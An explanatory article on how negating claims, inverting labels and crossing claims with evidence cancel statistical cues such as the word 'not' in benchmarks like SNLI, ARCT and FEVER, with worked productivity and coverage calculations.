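# Negating claims and inverting labels to cancel statistical cues in language benchmarks

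## Statistical cues in benchmarks and how they are detected

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with recorded answers. Researchers count how many tasks a computer model gets right and compare its score with those of other models or people. In a language benchmark, each example consists of some text and a short list of possible answers, and the answer recorded as correct is the example's label. An example might be a four-sentence story with two possible endings, where the label is the ending that belongs to the story.

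Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers use to train a model, and a test split, which they use to score it on examples not used in training. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it a little more on examples of one task. Most testing of large language models now skips fine-tuning. The tester puts the text and the options into a prompt and records the answer.

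A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. One baseline is chance accuracy, the share of examples that random guessing gets right, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. If one label is more common than the rest, a model can do slightly better than chance by always giving that label, so the score from that strategy is a fairer baseline.

A model can score far above the floor without being able to do the task. The story task above is a real one, and models did well on it while ignoring the stories. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, recount that the length, sentiment and negations of the endings were enough for high accuracy. A cue is a surface feature, like these, that lets a model predict the label without doing the task.

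### How crowdworkers put cues into SNLI

The best-documented case is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues released in 2015 with more than 550,000 examples. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is, "contradiction" that it is definitely false, and "neutral" that it could be true or false. The team showed crowdworkers (paid online workers) a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one per label.

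People who have to write false sentences for one caption after another soon find that negation is a quick way to do it. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction in SNLI or its successor MultiNLI. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody", all of them contradictions, and 31 containing "no", of which 84% were contradictions.

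Workers' habits produced other cues besides negation. Captions mostly describe people doing things, so workers often contradicted them by saying the people were asleep, and "sleeping" became a cue for contradiction. "Cat" became one too, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have contributed. Their example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into a sentence about animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" both became cues for entailment. Length was also a cue, since half of the neutral hypotheses had nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. These cues don't make any single example wrong; the problem, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, is how the words are distributed across the labels.

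### The partial-input test

The partial-input test can detect cues without anyone having to guess which words are suspicious, as a word list requires. The tester deletes a part of every example that is necessary for doing the task as intended, keeps the labels, trains a model on the remaining training data, and scores it on test data with the same part removed. In SNLI, the deleted part is the premise, because a hypothesis such as "Nobody is outside" can't be judged as entailed or contradicted without one. If the model clearly beats always choosing the most common label, the remaining text carries information about the label.

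Always guessing the most common label scores 34.3% on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the hypothesis, treated as a bag of words and word pairs, and it reached 67.0%. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on hypotheses alone, and it reached 69.0%. They tested it on ten inference datasets, and it beat the most-common-label baseline on six, by the widest margin on SNLI. It did no better than the baseline on the other four, so cues this strong are not inevitable.

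Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not obviously help. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, against 72% on the human-written ones. The word "not" was again a cue, with 94% of its 8,068 occurrences in Mistral's training hypotheses appearing in contradictions. These are old models and their output was deliberately left unfiltered, so a careful builder today could surely do better. An inference dataset on Southeast Asian culture may be an example. *SEA-NLI* (2026) reports that two models given only its hypotheses scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing. These are F1 scores, though, which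 also drop when a model gives nearly everything the same label, so they are weaker evidence than they appear.

A dataset may still contain cues when a partial-input test finds none. A better model might have found a cue that the tested model missed, and the test cannot detect a cue that depends on the deleted and remaining parts together. If the test does find a cue, a model that receives the whole example may still not use it.

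The result also depends on whether the tester trains the model or only prompts it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested the small model Qwen3-4B both ways on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question. With the questions hidden, the prompted model picked the right option 23% of the time, where chance is 10%. After fine-tuning on the options alone, it scored 41%. Training comes closer to measuring how much the remaining text reveals about the answers, because prompting only measures what the model can already do with that text.

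### Applicability, productivity and coverage

The partial-input test tells a benchmark's builders that something leaks. To say how much a particular word leaks, Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, defined three quantities for tasks with two options. (The word that concerned them was "not", on which the language model BERT turned out to rely.) For a word k and a dataset of n examples:

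- applicability α = the number of examples in which exactly one of the two options contains k
- productivity π = the number of those examples in which the option containing k is correct, divided by α
- coverage ξ = α / n

Here is an invented dataset of five examples, with "not" as the word.

| | Context | Option 1 | Option 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bakery is closed. | The bakery is selling bread. | The bakery is not selling bread. | 2 |
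| 2 | The bridge is too low for lorries. | Lorries should not go this way. | Lorries should go this way. | 1 |
| 3 | Ben has a valid ticket. | The guard will not let Ben board. | The guard will let Ben board. | 2 |
| 4 | The kettle has just boiled. | The water is hot. | The water is cold. | 1 |
| 5 | Mia is allergic to nuts. | Mia should not eat the plain rice. | Mia should not eat the almond cake. | 2 |

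The word "not" cannot help anyone choose in example 4, where neither option contains it, or in example 5, where both do. That leaves examples 1, 2 and 3, so α = 3. The option with "not" is correct in examples 1 and 2 and wrong in example 3, so π = 2/3, or about 0.67. Coverage is 3/5, or 0.6.

Productivity says how good the cue is where it applies, and coverage says how often it applies. A model that always takes the option with "not", and tosses a coin when the word does not decide, will on average score

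ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

That is ten points above chance for a model that never uses the context. The same expression can be written as 1/2 + ξ(π − 1/2), so a cue is useful only if its coverage ξ is reasonably large and its productivity π is far enough from one half. A word that is always right but applies to one example in a hundred adds half a percentage point. A productivity well below one half is as useful as one well above it, because the model can choose the other option. The number of examples also matters. A productivity of 0.67 over three examples is no evidence of a cue, since three coin tosses give two or more heads half the time, but the same productivity over a thousand examples would be evidence.

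### Cues in current benchmarks

Two recent lines of evidence suggest that statistical cues are still a problem in benchmarks, even though SNLI is more than ten years old and researchers no longer routinely train models on the benchmark used to test them. The two lines of evidence point to slightly different problems.

Testing a model without the visual input can reveal statistical cues in benchmarks about pictures and video. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split a benchmark's test questions into five parts, fine-tuned a text-only model (Qwen2-7B) on the questions and answers in four parts, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, which has questions about filmed indoor spaces, and from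 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, which includes questions about which of two objects is closer. The scores are based on the probability that the model gave to the right option and, for questions with a numerical answer, on how close it came.

Both benchmarks generate their questions from templates, and the regularities are easy to see. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase in none of 42. On MMMU, a harder test of subject knowledge without such templates, the fine-tuning did not improve the score, which went from 34.2 to 33.6. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to what it had already learned.

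Developers acting in good faith can pick up a benchmark's cues without training on its test answers, because they do train on similar data. The same team generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using other rooms, and fine-tuned a video model on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so a model could achieve nearly all of the apparent improvement in vision without seeing the video.

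The other line of evidence involves no training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models the answer options of 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with the questions hidden. All twelve beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where chance is about 25%. The team then read samples of the reasoning that three of the models wrote out before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but much of it was more sophisticated. The models often tried to infer the missing question, and when they did so and answered correctly on ARC, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer, but if it is roughly accurate, a good part of this success does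 not come from cues in the sense used here.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a similar result for an examination for Ukrainian judges, which has 11,990 questions with four options each. Choosing options by length or position gave the right answer at most 30.1% of the time. Shown only the options, GPT-5.6 got 51.5% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3% on a subset that Ovcharov had filtered to remove guessable questions. Strong models can apparently often tell which of four legal statements is real law. The models may instead have memorized the published exam, but Ovcharov looked for signs of this and found none.

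Most of the other models did far worse. Partial-input tests can also mislead when a model favors certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" 92% of the time, and "A" was correct in 29% of the questions, so its score of 29.2% could easily be mistaken for a sign of a small leak. After Ovcharov subtracted the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone, only four of eighteen models had more than about three points left. GPT-5.6 had 26.5.

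Ovcharov tried the obvious repair, which is to remove the examples that a model can answer from partial input. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted every question eight times with the question text hidden and the options shuffled, and Ovcharov dropped those it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, which is below chance. GPT-5.6's 51.5% was on these same questions, so filtering with one model can leave cues that a stronger model can use.

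Deleting examples can also create cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a dataset builder removes every SNLI contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and its presence then rules out a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead of trying to remove them.

A mirrored example does this for one example at a time. Changing the context of the closed bakery example in the table to "The bakery is open", with both options unchanged, makes "The bakery is selling bread" the correct answer. The recorded label then has to change from option 2 to option 1, a step known as label inversion. The option with "not" is now correct in one of the two examples, so its productivity is one half, and a model that always chooses it gets one of the two right.

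## Negated claims in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

A mirrored example is valid only if the changed context makes the other option correct. This holds for the bakery example, but it would not hold in most benchmarks, where options are wrong for different reasons and a changed context may leave no correct option. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) is an exception because crowdworkers wrote each wrong option to support the opposite claim. This allowed Niven and Kao to mirror the whole test set in 2019.

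### The task

Arguments usually leave an assumption unstated. Someone who says "It's raining, so you should take an umbrella" is assuming that it is bad to get wet. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of assumption, which links a reason to a claim, a "warrant". In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) turned finding the warrant into a test. Each example gives the title and a short description of a debate, a reason, a claim and two candidate warrants. The task is to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim.

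The arguments come from readers' comments on the debate pages of the *New York Times*. One commenter wanted to make it illegal to declaw cats, because cats need their claws "for defense and instinct". Crowdworkers first had to imagine the opposite claim, that declawing should be legal, and find an assumption under which the same reason would support it. One answer was "most house cats don't face enemies". They then changed that sentence as little as possible to make it support the original claim, which gave "most house cats face enemies". The correct option is therefore an edited version of the wrong one.

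Habernal and colleagues showed other workers each wrong warrant with the opposite claim and asked which of two reasons belonged with them. The workers picked the right reason for 3,791 of 5,342 warrants. The team then dropped the 30% of these that workers rated least logical. A last round of checks confirmed that only one of the two warrants fitted each argument, and an expert settled the disputed cases, leaving 1,970 examples. In a separate survey, 173 people answered ten test questions each and got 79.8% right on average. Those with extensive training in reasoning or logic got 90.9%.

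Niven and Kao explain their method with an argument about Google. The reason is that nobody has to use Google, and both versions of the example offer the same two warrants, A and B:

| Version | Claim | Correct warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Google is not a harmful monopoly | A: Other search engines do not redirect to Google |
| Mirrored | Google is a harmful monopoly | B: All other search engines redirect to Google |

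Under warrant A, people who go to another search engine stay there. They have a real choice, so Google is not a harmful monopoly. Under warrant B the choice is an illusion, because everyone ends up at Google anyway, and the same reason now leads to the opposite conclusion. Writing R for the reason and C for the claim:

R and A → C

R and B → not C

The second line holds because a crowdworker wrote B to make it hold. Negating the claim therefore makes B the correct answer, and the label is inverted to match. If B had been an ordinary wrong option, such as "Google has a colorful logo", neither warrant would support the negated claim and the mirrored example would have no answer.

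The mirrored arguments are probably a little less natural than the originals. Habernal and colleagues kept only arguments whose reason favored the original claim even without a warrant, so in a mirrored example the reason favors the opposite of the claim. Niven and Kao's way of reading the examples reflects this, as they join the original warrant to the reason with "and since" and the alternative with "but since".

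### How negation became a cue

The task's builders noticed the problem with negation themselves. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) reports on a competition in which 21 systems attempted the task. The best system answered 71.2% of the 444 test questions correctly, and the second best 60.6%. Only the top three did significantly better than random guessing.

The team found that the correct warrant contained a negation, such as "not", "don't" or "can't", in all 32 questions that every system answered correctly. In the 13 questions that every system answered incorrectly, the team found the opposite pattern, with the negation in the wrong warrant. One of these is a second question about Google, with the same claim and reason as the one above. Its correct warrant is that people can opt out of being indexed by the search engine, and its wrong warrant is that they cannot.

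The cue came from how the crowdworkers wrote the warrants. They often wrote the wrong warrant as a plain assertion, and adding "not" is the easiest small change that reverses an assertion. SNLI's workers had used the same shortcut to write contradictions.

As a remedy, Habernal and colleagues, who built ARCT, also proposed adding a second version of each test example with the opposite claim and the warrants switched. They wrote that this "would clearly penalize systems relying on simple features, such as negation". Niven and Kao carried out the idea the following year.

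### BERT's best run

By then a much stronger model, BERT, was available. Niven and Kao fine-tuned its large version, which has about 340 million parameters, on ARCT's 1,210 training examples, which come from debates of 2011 to 2015. They used the 316 validation examples, from 2016, to decide when to stop training. The test examples come from 2017.

BERT processes the claim and the reason together with one warrant and produces a number. It then does the same with the other warrant, and the warrant with the higher number is its answer. Because fine-tuning depends on chance, for instance on the order of the examples, Niven and Kao ran it with 20 different random seeds. In five runs the model failed to learn even the training data. The median accuracy on the test set was 71.2% and the best run reached 77.0%, less than three points below the 79.8% that people had averaged in the survey. (Niven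 and Kao call that figure the untrained human baseline, but it includes the participants who had training.)

This result surprised them because the task requires background knowledge that a model couldn't learn from 1,210 short arguments. In the question about Google, for example, seeing why redirecting matters requires knowing what a search engine is and how consumer choice bears on monopoly. They therefore looked for cues and found that "not" was the strongest single-word cue. The table gives its productivity (how often the warrant with "not" is correct when only one warrant has it) and its coverage (how often only one warrant has it). The last column gives the score of a model that picks the warrant with "not" when only one has it and guesses otherwise, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

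| | Productivity | Coverage | Score from "not" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

The word "not" is a useful cue in the training set but nearly useless in the test set, so it can't by itself explain a score of 71% or 77%. Niven and Kao found other cues, including common words like "is", "do" and "are", and word pairs like "will not" and "cannot". They also found that "not" played a smaller part in the examples that were easy for BERT than in those that were easy for simpler models, which they took to mean that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use something subtler.

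Niven and Kao also trained and tested BERT on partial inputs. With only the warrants, its median score was 67.5% and its best was 71.2%. Adding the reason raised the best score by 3.8 points, and adding the claim instead raised it by 2.0. Together, these gains equal the 5.8-point gap between 71.2% and BERT's best score on the full input, 77.0%, and Niven and Kao concluded that cues account for all of BERT's performance.

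The sum is weak evidence, because there is no reason why the best of 20 runs in one set-up should add to the best of 20 in another, and the medians behave differently. They fell to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added, probably because more of those runs failed to train. The partial-input tests show that BERT could reach most of its accuracy without an argument to evaluate. Finding out whether it also used the claim when it had one requires a test on which warrants alone are no help.

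### The mirrored test set

Niven and Kao negated the claim and inverted the label in each validation and test example, then added the new examples to the originals. This doubled the validation set to 632 examples and the test set to 888. Habernal and colleagues had written two opposing claims for every debate, so the negation of most claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset. A native English speaker negated the rest by hand.

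Suppose a model receives only the warrants from the Google pair, and gives warrant A a score of 1.3 and warrant B a score of 0.4. On the original example it picks A, which is correct. The mirrored example has the same two warrants, so the scores are the same and the model picks A again, which is now wrong. A model that scores B higher gets the original wrong and the mirrored example right. Either way, the model gets exactly one of the two right, whatever cues in the warrants it uses. The same is true of a model that also receives the reason, since the reason doesn't change either.

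These are BERT's scores on the two test sets, in percent:

| Input | Original, median | Original, best | Mirrored, median | Mirrored, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

The two rows without the claim had to come out at 50%, so they confirm that the construction worked but are not a finding about BERT. The extra 0.2 points amount to about two examples in 888, perhaps because of small wording differences between paired copies. The two rows with the claim could have come out differently. If BERT had learned to connect the claim with the warrant, it could have scored well above 50% on the full input. Its best run scored 53.3%, about what the best of 20 sets of random guesses on 888 examples would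 score.

A model that always follows a warrant cue gets the same score as random guessing, so a score near 50% does not mean that BERT was guessing. The paper gives no separate results for the original and mirrored halves of the test. If a typical run still got 71% of the originals right, it must have got only about 30% of the mirrored examples right.

Niven and Kao later found a bug in how their code set the random seeds and reran the experiments. The finding held. BERT's median was 69.0% on the original test and 50.9% on the mirrored one, with best runs of 77.5% and 53.9%. But the best run of the smaller version of BERT rose from 68.5% to 72.5% on the original test, apparently just because the examples came in a different order. This is a good reason to give the medians more weight than the famous 77%.

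### What the model had trained on

The result depends on the training data, which the first published version of the paper described incorrectly. For the mirrored test, BERT trained on the 1,210 original examples plus an order-swapped copy of each, in which the two warrants trade places and the label index changes to match. If an example lists "Other search engines do not redirect to Google" first and has the label 0, its copy lists that sentence second and has the label 1. Niven and Kao describe this as inverting the label, which is easy to confuse with the mirroring used in the test. Unlike mirroring, which makes the other warrant correct, swapping the order keeps both the claim and the correct warrant the same.

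Order-swapped copies can stop a model from favoring whichever option comes first, but they don't remove word cues. If the correct warrant contains "not" in the original, it also does in the copy, so the word's productivity in training stays at 0.65 and its coverage at 0.66.

For BERT the copies should hardly have mattered at all. It scores each warrant separately, and if the scores are a and b, the probability that it gives to the first of them is

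eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

in whichever order the warrants stand. Training on an order-swapped copy is therefore much like training on the same example twice. This fits with a footnote in which Niven and Kao say that they got comparable results without the copies.

The July 2019 version of the paper presented the training set as mirrored too, and a table caption in the corrected version still refers to "adversarial training and validation sets" ("adversarial" is Niven and Kao's word for mirrored). In the correction, they state that the training claims were the original ones. They say this matters because it keeps the model from exploiting cues that involve the claim and the warrant together.

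Niven and Kao had evidence that such joint cues were a problem. A model also trained on negated claims scored above chance on the mirrored test, which they attributed to regularities across claims and warrants. The Google pair shows how that could work. The claim and its correct warrant both contain "not" in the original example, and both lack it in the mirrored one. A model that picks the warrant that matches the claim on "not" gets both examples right without knowing anything about search engines. A later section explains why mirroring leaves cues like this in place. Niven and Kao's explanation is plausible, but they reported the result in a footnote without scores and promised the details in a later paper. This evidence alone can't rule out that part of the gain came from learning the task.

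An earlier experiment used the same kind of training data. In their first paper on the task, Habernal and colleagues found that adding copies of the training examples with the two warrants in swapped order made their small neural networks more accurate. The order could affect these networks because they took both warrants as input at once. The team then tried adding copies with the opposite claim and the other warrant as the correct answer. With these in the training set, the networks did no better than guessing on the original test.

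Habernal and colleagues suspected that the networks could not tell the opposing claims apart, because the two usually differ by little more than a negation. They may be right, but the networks also had little left to learn. Once every example has a meaning-changed copy, no word in the warrants predicts the label, so a network that had relied on such words would drop to chance, even on a test where those words still predicted the label. The drop was small because the best of these networks had only reached 56.0% before.

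The combinations of training and test data are easy to mix up:

| Study | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habernal and colleagues | Original and order-swapped | Original | Best network 56.0% |
| Habernal and colleagues | Meaning-changed copies added | Original | Chance |
| Niven and Kao | Original | Original | BERT median 71.2%, best 77.0% |
| Niven and Kao | Original and order-swapped | Mirrored | BERT median 50.5%, best 53.3% |
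| Niven and Kao | Negated claims included | Mirrored | Above chance, no figure given |

The well-known fall from 77% to 53% is thus the difference between BERT's scores on two tests, with training data full of warrant cues in both cases. It is strong evidence about what BERT learned from those data, but weaker evidence about what it could have learned from better data. This distinction is relevant to Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

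### Scores without training on the task

A model that has never trained on ARCT can't have learned that "not" is a good bet there. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested nine models in this way, on both the original and the mirrored version. They joined the reason, one warrant and the claim into a single sentence, did the same with the other warrant, and counted the sentence that the model found more probable as its answer. The score of a sentence with n words was the average log probability of its words:

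score = (1/n) × Σ log P(word | context)

The context is the preceding words for models like GPT-2 and all the other words in the sentence for models like BERT. Dividing by n keeps sentences from being penalized merely for their length.

All nine models, four of which are shown in the table, did better on the mirrored version than on the original. The mirrored version appears to include the original examples, as Niven and Kao's does, so the last column gives the estimated accuracy on the new half alone (twice the mirrored score minus the original score).

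| Model | Original | Mirrored version | New half, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 46.2% | 52.7% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 47.7% | 51.7% | 56% |
| XLNet-large | 56.3% | 57.0% | 58% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.3% | 59.9% | 66% |

The order in which the crowdworkers wrote the warrants likely explains why the version meant to be harder was easier. Habernal and colleagues had remarked that the correct warrant, being an edited version of the wrong one, might be less coherent, and when they tried a simple language model on the task, they had it choose the *less* probable warrant. A model that scores fluent text higher will then tend to choose the wrong warrant on the original examples and the correct one on the mirrored examples. This bias cancels out over the two halves together, as does any other bias that depends on the warrants alone.

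RoBERTa-large's 59.9% on the mirrored version is more interesting than its 54.3% on the original, because the ten points above chance can't come from the warrants alone. But the model may have scored them without following the argument. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues print, "and since" introduces the warrant for the original claim and "but since" introduces the other one. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, a model could often choose correctly from the conjunction and the claim, without connecting the warrant to anything. The reason usually favors the original claim, so "but" fits well before the opposite claim and badly before the original one, whatever the warrant says.

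A smaller experiment in the same paper also suggests caution. Zhou and colleagues took examples from ARCT and two other datasets, made small changes that altered the correct answer, and counted how often a model was right on both versions or wrong on both. Random guessing would produce this result for half of the pairs. RoBERTa-large produced it for 29% of the pairs made by adding words and 33% of those made by deleting words. In most pairs, then, the model gave the same answer to both versions even though the correct answer had changed.

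### Recent models

*Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) reports that training GPT-2 on artificial, logically valid arguments did not change its performance on ARCT. Perhaps this is to be expected, since the hard part of an ARCT question is usually knowing how the world works.

Current models have far more knowledge about the world, and they score much higher on the original version. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) prompted a range of language models, without fine-tuning them, on 46 argumentation tasks, including choosing the warrant in ARCT. The scores below are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two labels. Macro F1 should be close to accuracy here because the correct warrant is equally likely to be in either position.

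| Model | No examples in the prompt | Four examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22b | 0.652 | 0.779 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.549 |

The scores in the last column are low partly because Ajjour and colleagues replaced unusable answers with random ones. Qwen3 often ran out of space before it finished reasoning, and Llama often didn't follow the required answer format. The best score, 0.908, is about the same as that of people with extensive training in reasoning. None of these models is among the strongest now available.

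The word "not" can't explain a score like that, since following it gives 51.5% on the test set, and four examples are too few to learn subtler word statistics from. But there are other ways to choose a warrant without considering the claim. The test questions and answers have been public since 2018, so a model may have seen them in training. A well-informed model could also choose whichever warrant is true, such as the one saying that other search engines do not redirect to Google. That strategy would work on many original examples, because commenters presumably tend to argue from true premises, but it would fail on their mirrored partners, where the correct warrant is often the false one.

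The mirrored test would expose both shortcuts, but there seems to be no published score on it for any model released since 2023. Ajjour and colleagues list only the original dataset. Feng and Hunter (2026) also appear to include only the original in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part.) They describe the original task, cite only its creators, and don't mention negated claims.

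Feng and Hunter tested ARCT arguments with a system that translates the reason, the warrant and the claim into logical formulas, treats terms with similar enough meanings as the same, and checks whether the claim follows. With the correct warrant from the dataset, the claim followed in 29.2% of cases, hardly more than the 27.6% without any warrant. When a language model wrote three intermediate steps to replace the warrant, the figure rose to 56.0%. The system doesn't choose between two warrants, so 50% is not chance, and these figures aren't comparable with the others for ARCT. The low figures probably reflect the limits of the translation into logic and how much an everyday argument still leaves out after someone has supplied its warrant.

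Human scores on the mirrored version are also missing. Zhou and colleagues list 90.9% for both versions, but they seem to have carried this figure over from the original, where Habernal and colleagues measured it for people with extensive training. If people find the mirrored arguments less natural, their true score may be lower, and models' scores would need to be compared with that lower figure. Both gaps would be easy to fill, since the 888 questions are short and Niven and Kao have put them online.

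## Crossed claims and evidence in the fact-checking dataset FEVER

The mirrored version of ARCT changed the claims but kept the warrants the same. A fact-checking example consists of a claim and evidence, and a tester can rewrite both. Pairing each version of the claim with each version of the evidence gives four examples in which neither text alone predicts the label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a test like this for the dataset FEVER in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, after finding that a model could label many of the dataset's claims without seeing any evidence.

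### How annotators wrote the claims

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes 185,445 short claims, each with one of three labels. A claim is "supported" or "refuted" if sentences in Wikipedia support or refute it, and "not enough info" if no sentences there do either. The label describes how the claim relates to the evidence, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. For instance, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Without more explicit evidence, Thorne and colleagues wanted that claim labelled "not enough info".

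The full task includes searching Wikipedia for evidence. Most of the experiments below skip the search and give the model one evidence sentence along with the claim. This makes the task much like SNLI, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

Annotators turned a sentence from a popular Wikipedia page into true claims. They then altered these claims by paraphrasing or negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues gave them more examples and had the interface highlight altered claims that contained the word. These changes may have kept some uses of "not" out of the dataset, but annotators also used other stock phrases, such as "failed to" and "yet to".

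### What the claim gives away

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone, and it labeled 61.7% of the development set correctly. The three labels are equally common there, so chance is 33.3%. NSMN, the leading system from a FEVER competition, used the evidence as well and scored 69.7%, only eight points more.

BERT might have managed this by picking up telltale phrases or by using facts learned from Wikipedia, which was part of its training data. Schuster and colleagues report that it correctly labeled "Trevor Griffiths was born on April 4, 1935" from the claim alone. To separate the two explanations, they trained an older model, InferSent, on the claims. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones.

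A model that starts with no knowledge of the world can get 21 points above chance, so the phrases matter a great deal. The comparison is weaker evidence about BERT, which learned far more in pretraining than InferSent's word representations contain. Some of the 7.6 points between 54.1% and 61.7% could well come from world knowledge.

To find the phrases, Schuster and colleagues ranked all pairs of neighboring words by local mutual information (LMI). For a word pair w and a label l:

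LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that are in claims with label l, and p(l) is that label's share of all word-pair occurrences. Their ratio measures how much more often w occurs with the label than an average word pair does. The factor p(w, l) is the share of all word-pair occurrences that are w with label l, so it makes the score larger for common pairs. The formula therefore combines roughly what productivity and coverage measure separately. Ranking by p(l | w) alone would put many rare pairs at the top, since a pair that occurs once always has a share of 100% for some label.

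These are four of the ten word pairs with the highest LMI for "refuted":

| Word pair | LMI in training, in millionths | Share refuted, training | Share refuted, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

"Yet to" is a more reliable sign of a refuted claim than "did not", but it has half the LMI because it is rarer. Only half of the occurrences of "to be" are in refuted claims, but it is listed because it is common and only about a fifth of all training claims are refuted. The cues raise scores because they predict refuted claims at least as well in the development set as in training (last column).

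### Crossing an original pair with a new one

Suppose that evidence e refutes claim c. An annotator writes new evidence e′ that supports c, and a new claim c′ that e supports. The new texts must also have the same relation to each other as the original texts, so e′ has to refute c′. (For an original pair in which e supports c, "support" and "refute" trade places throughout.) One of Schuster and colleagues' examples, with the evidence reworded, gives these four pairs:

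| | Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, e (original) | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He spent 13 seasons as a point guard with the Lakers. | Refuted |
| c′, e′ | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | The Giants were the only team he ever had. | Refuted |
| c, e′ | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | The Giants were the only team he ever had. | Supported |
| c′, e | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He spent 13 seasons as a point guard with the Lakers. | Supported |

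Each claim now appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. The phrase "did not" is in one of the two claims, so it occurs in one refuted and one supported pair. "Lakers" is in both claims, so as a claim word it occurs in two refuted and two supported pairs. In general, a word that is in k of the two claims occurs in k refuted and k supported pairs, and its probability of going with either label is

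k / (k + k) = 0.5.

The same count applies to words in the evidence and to phrases of any length. Each additional group of four adds equally to both labels, so the probability stays at 0.5 for the whole set. The ratio in the LMI formula is then 0.5/0.5 = 1, whose logarithm is zero, so every phrase in a claim has an LMI of zero.

Crossing also makes factual knowledge no help to a model that ignores the evidence. Johnson really was a Laker, but half of the pairs have evidence from an invented world in which he wasn't.

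Crossing claims and evidence does not necessarily cancel cues that depend on both texts. In another example, the original claim is "Tim Roth is an English actor" and the original evidence calls him English, while the new claim and new evidence both say "American" instead. A model could get all four pairs right by checking whether the nationality in the claim also occurs in the evidence. This may be a fair way to check that claim, but it is shallow, and it would not work for the Magic Johnson example, where a claim that repeats "Lakers" from the original evidence can be either true or false.

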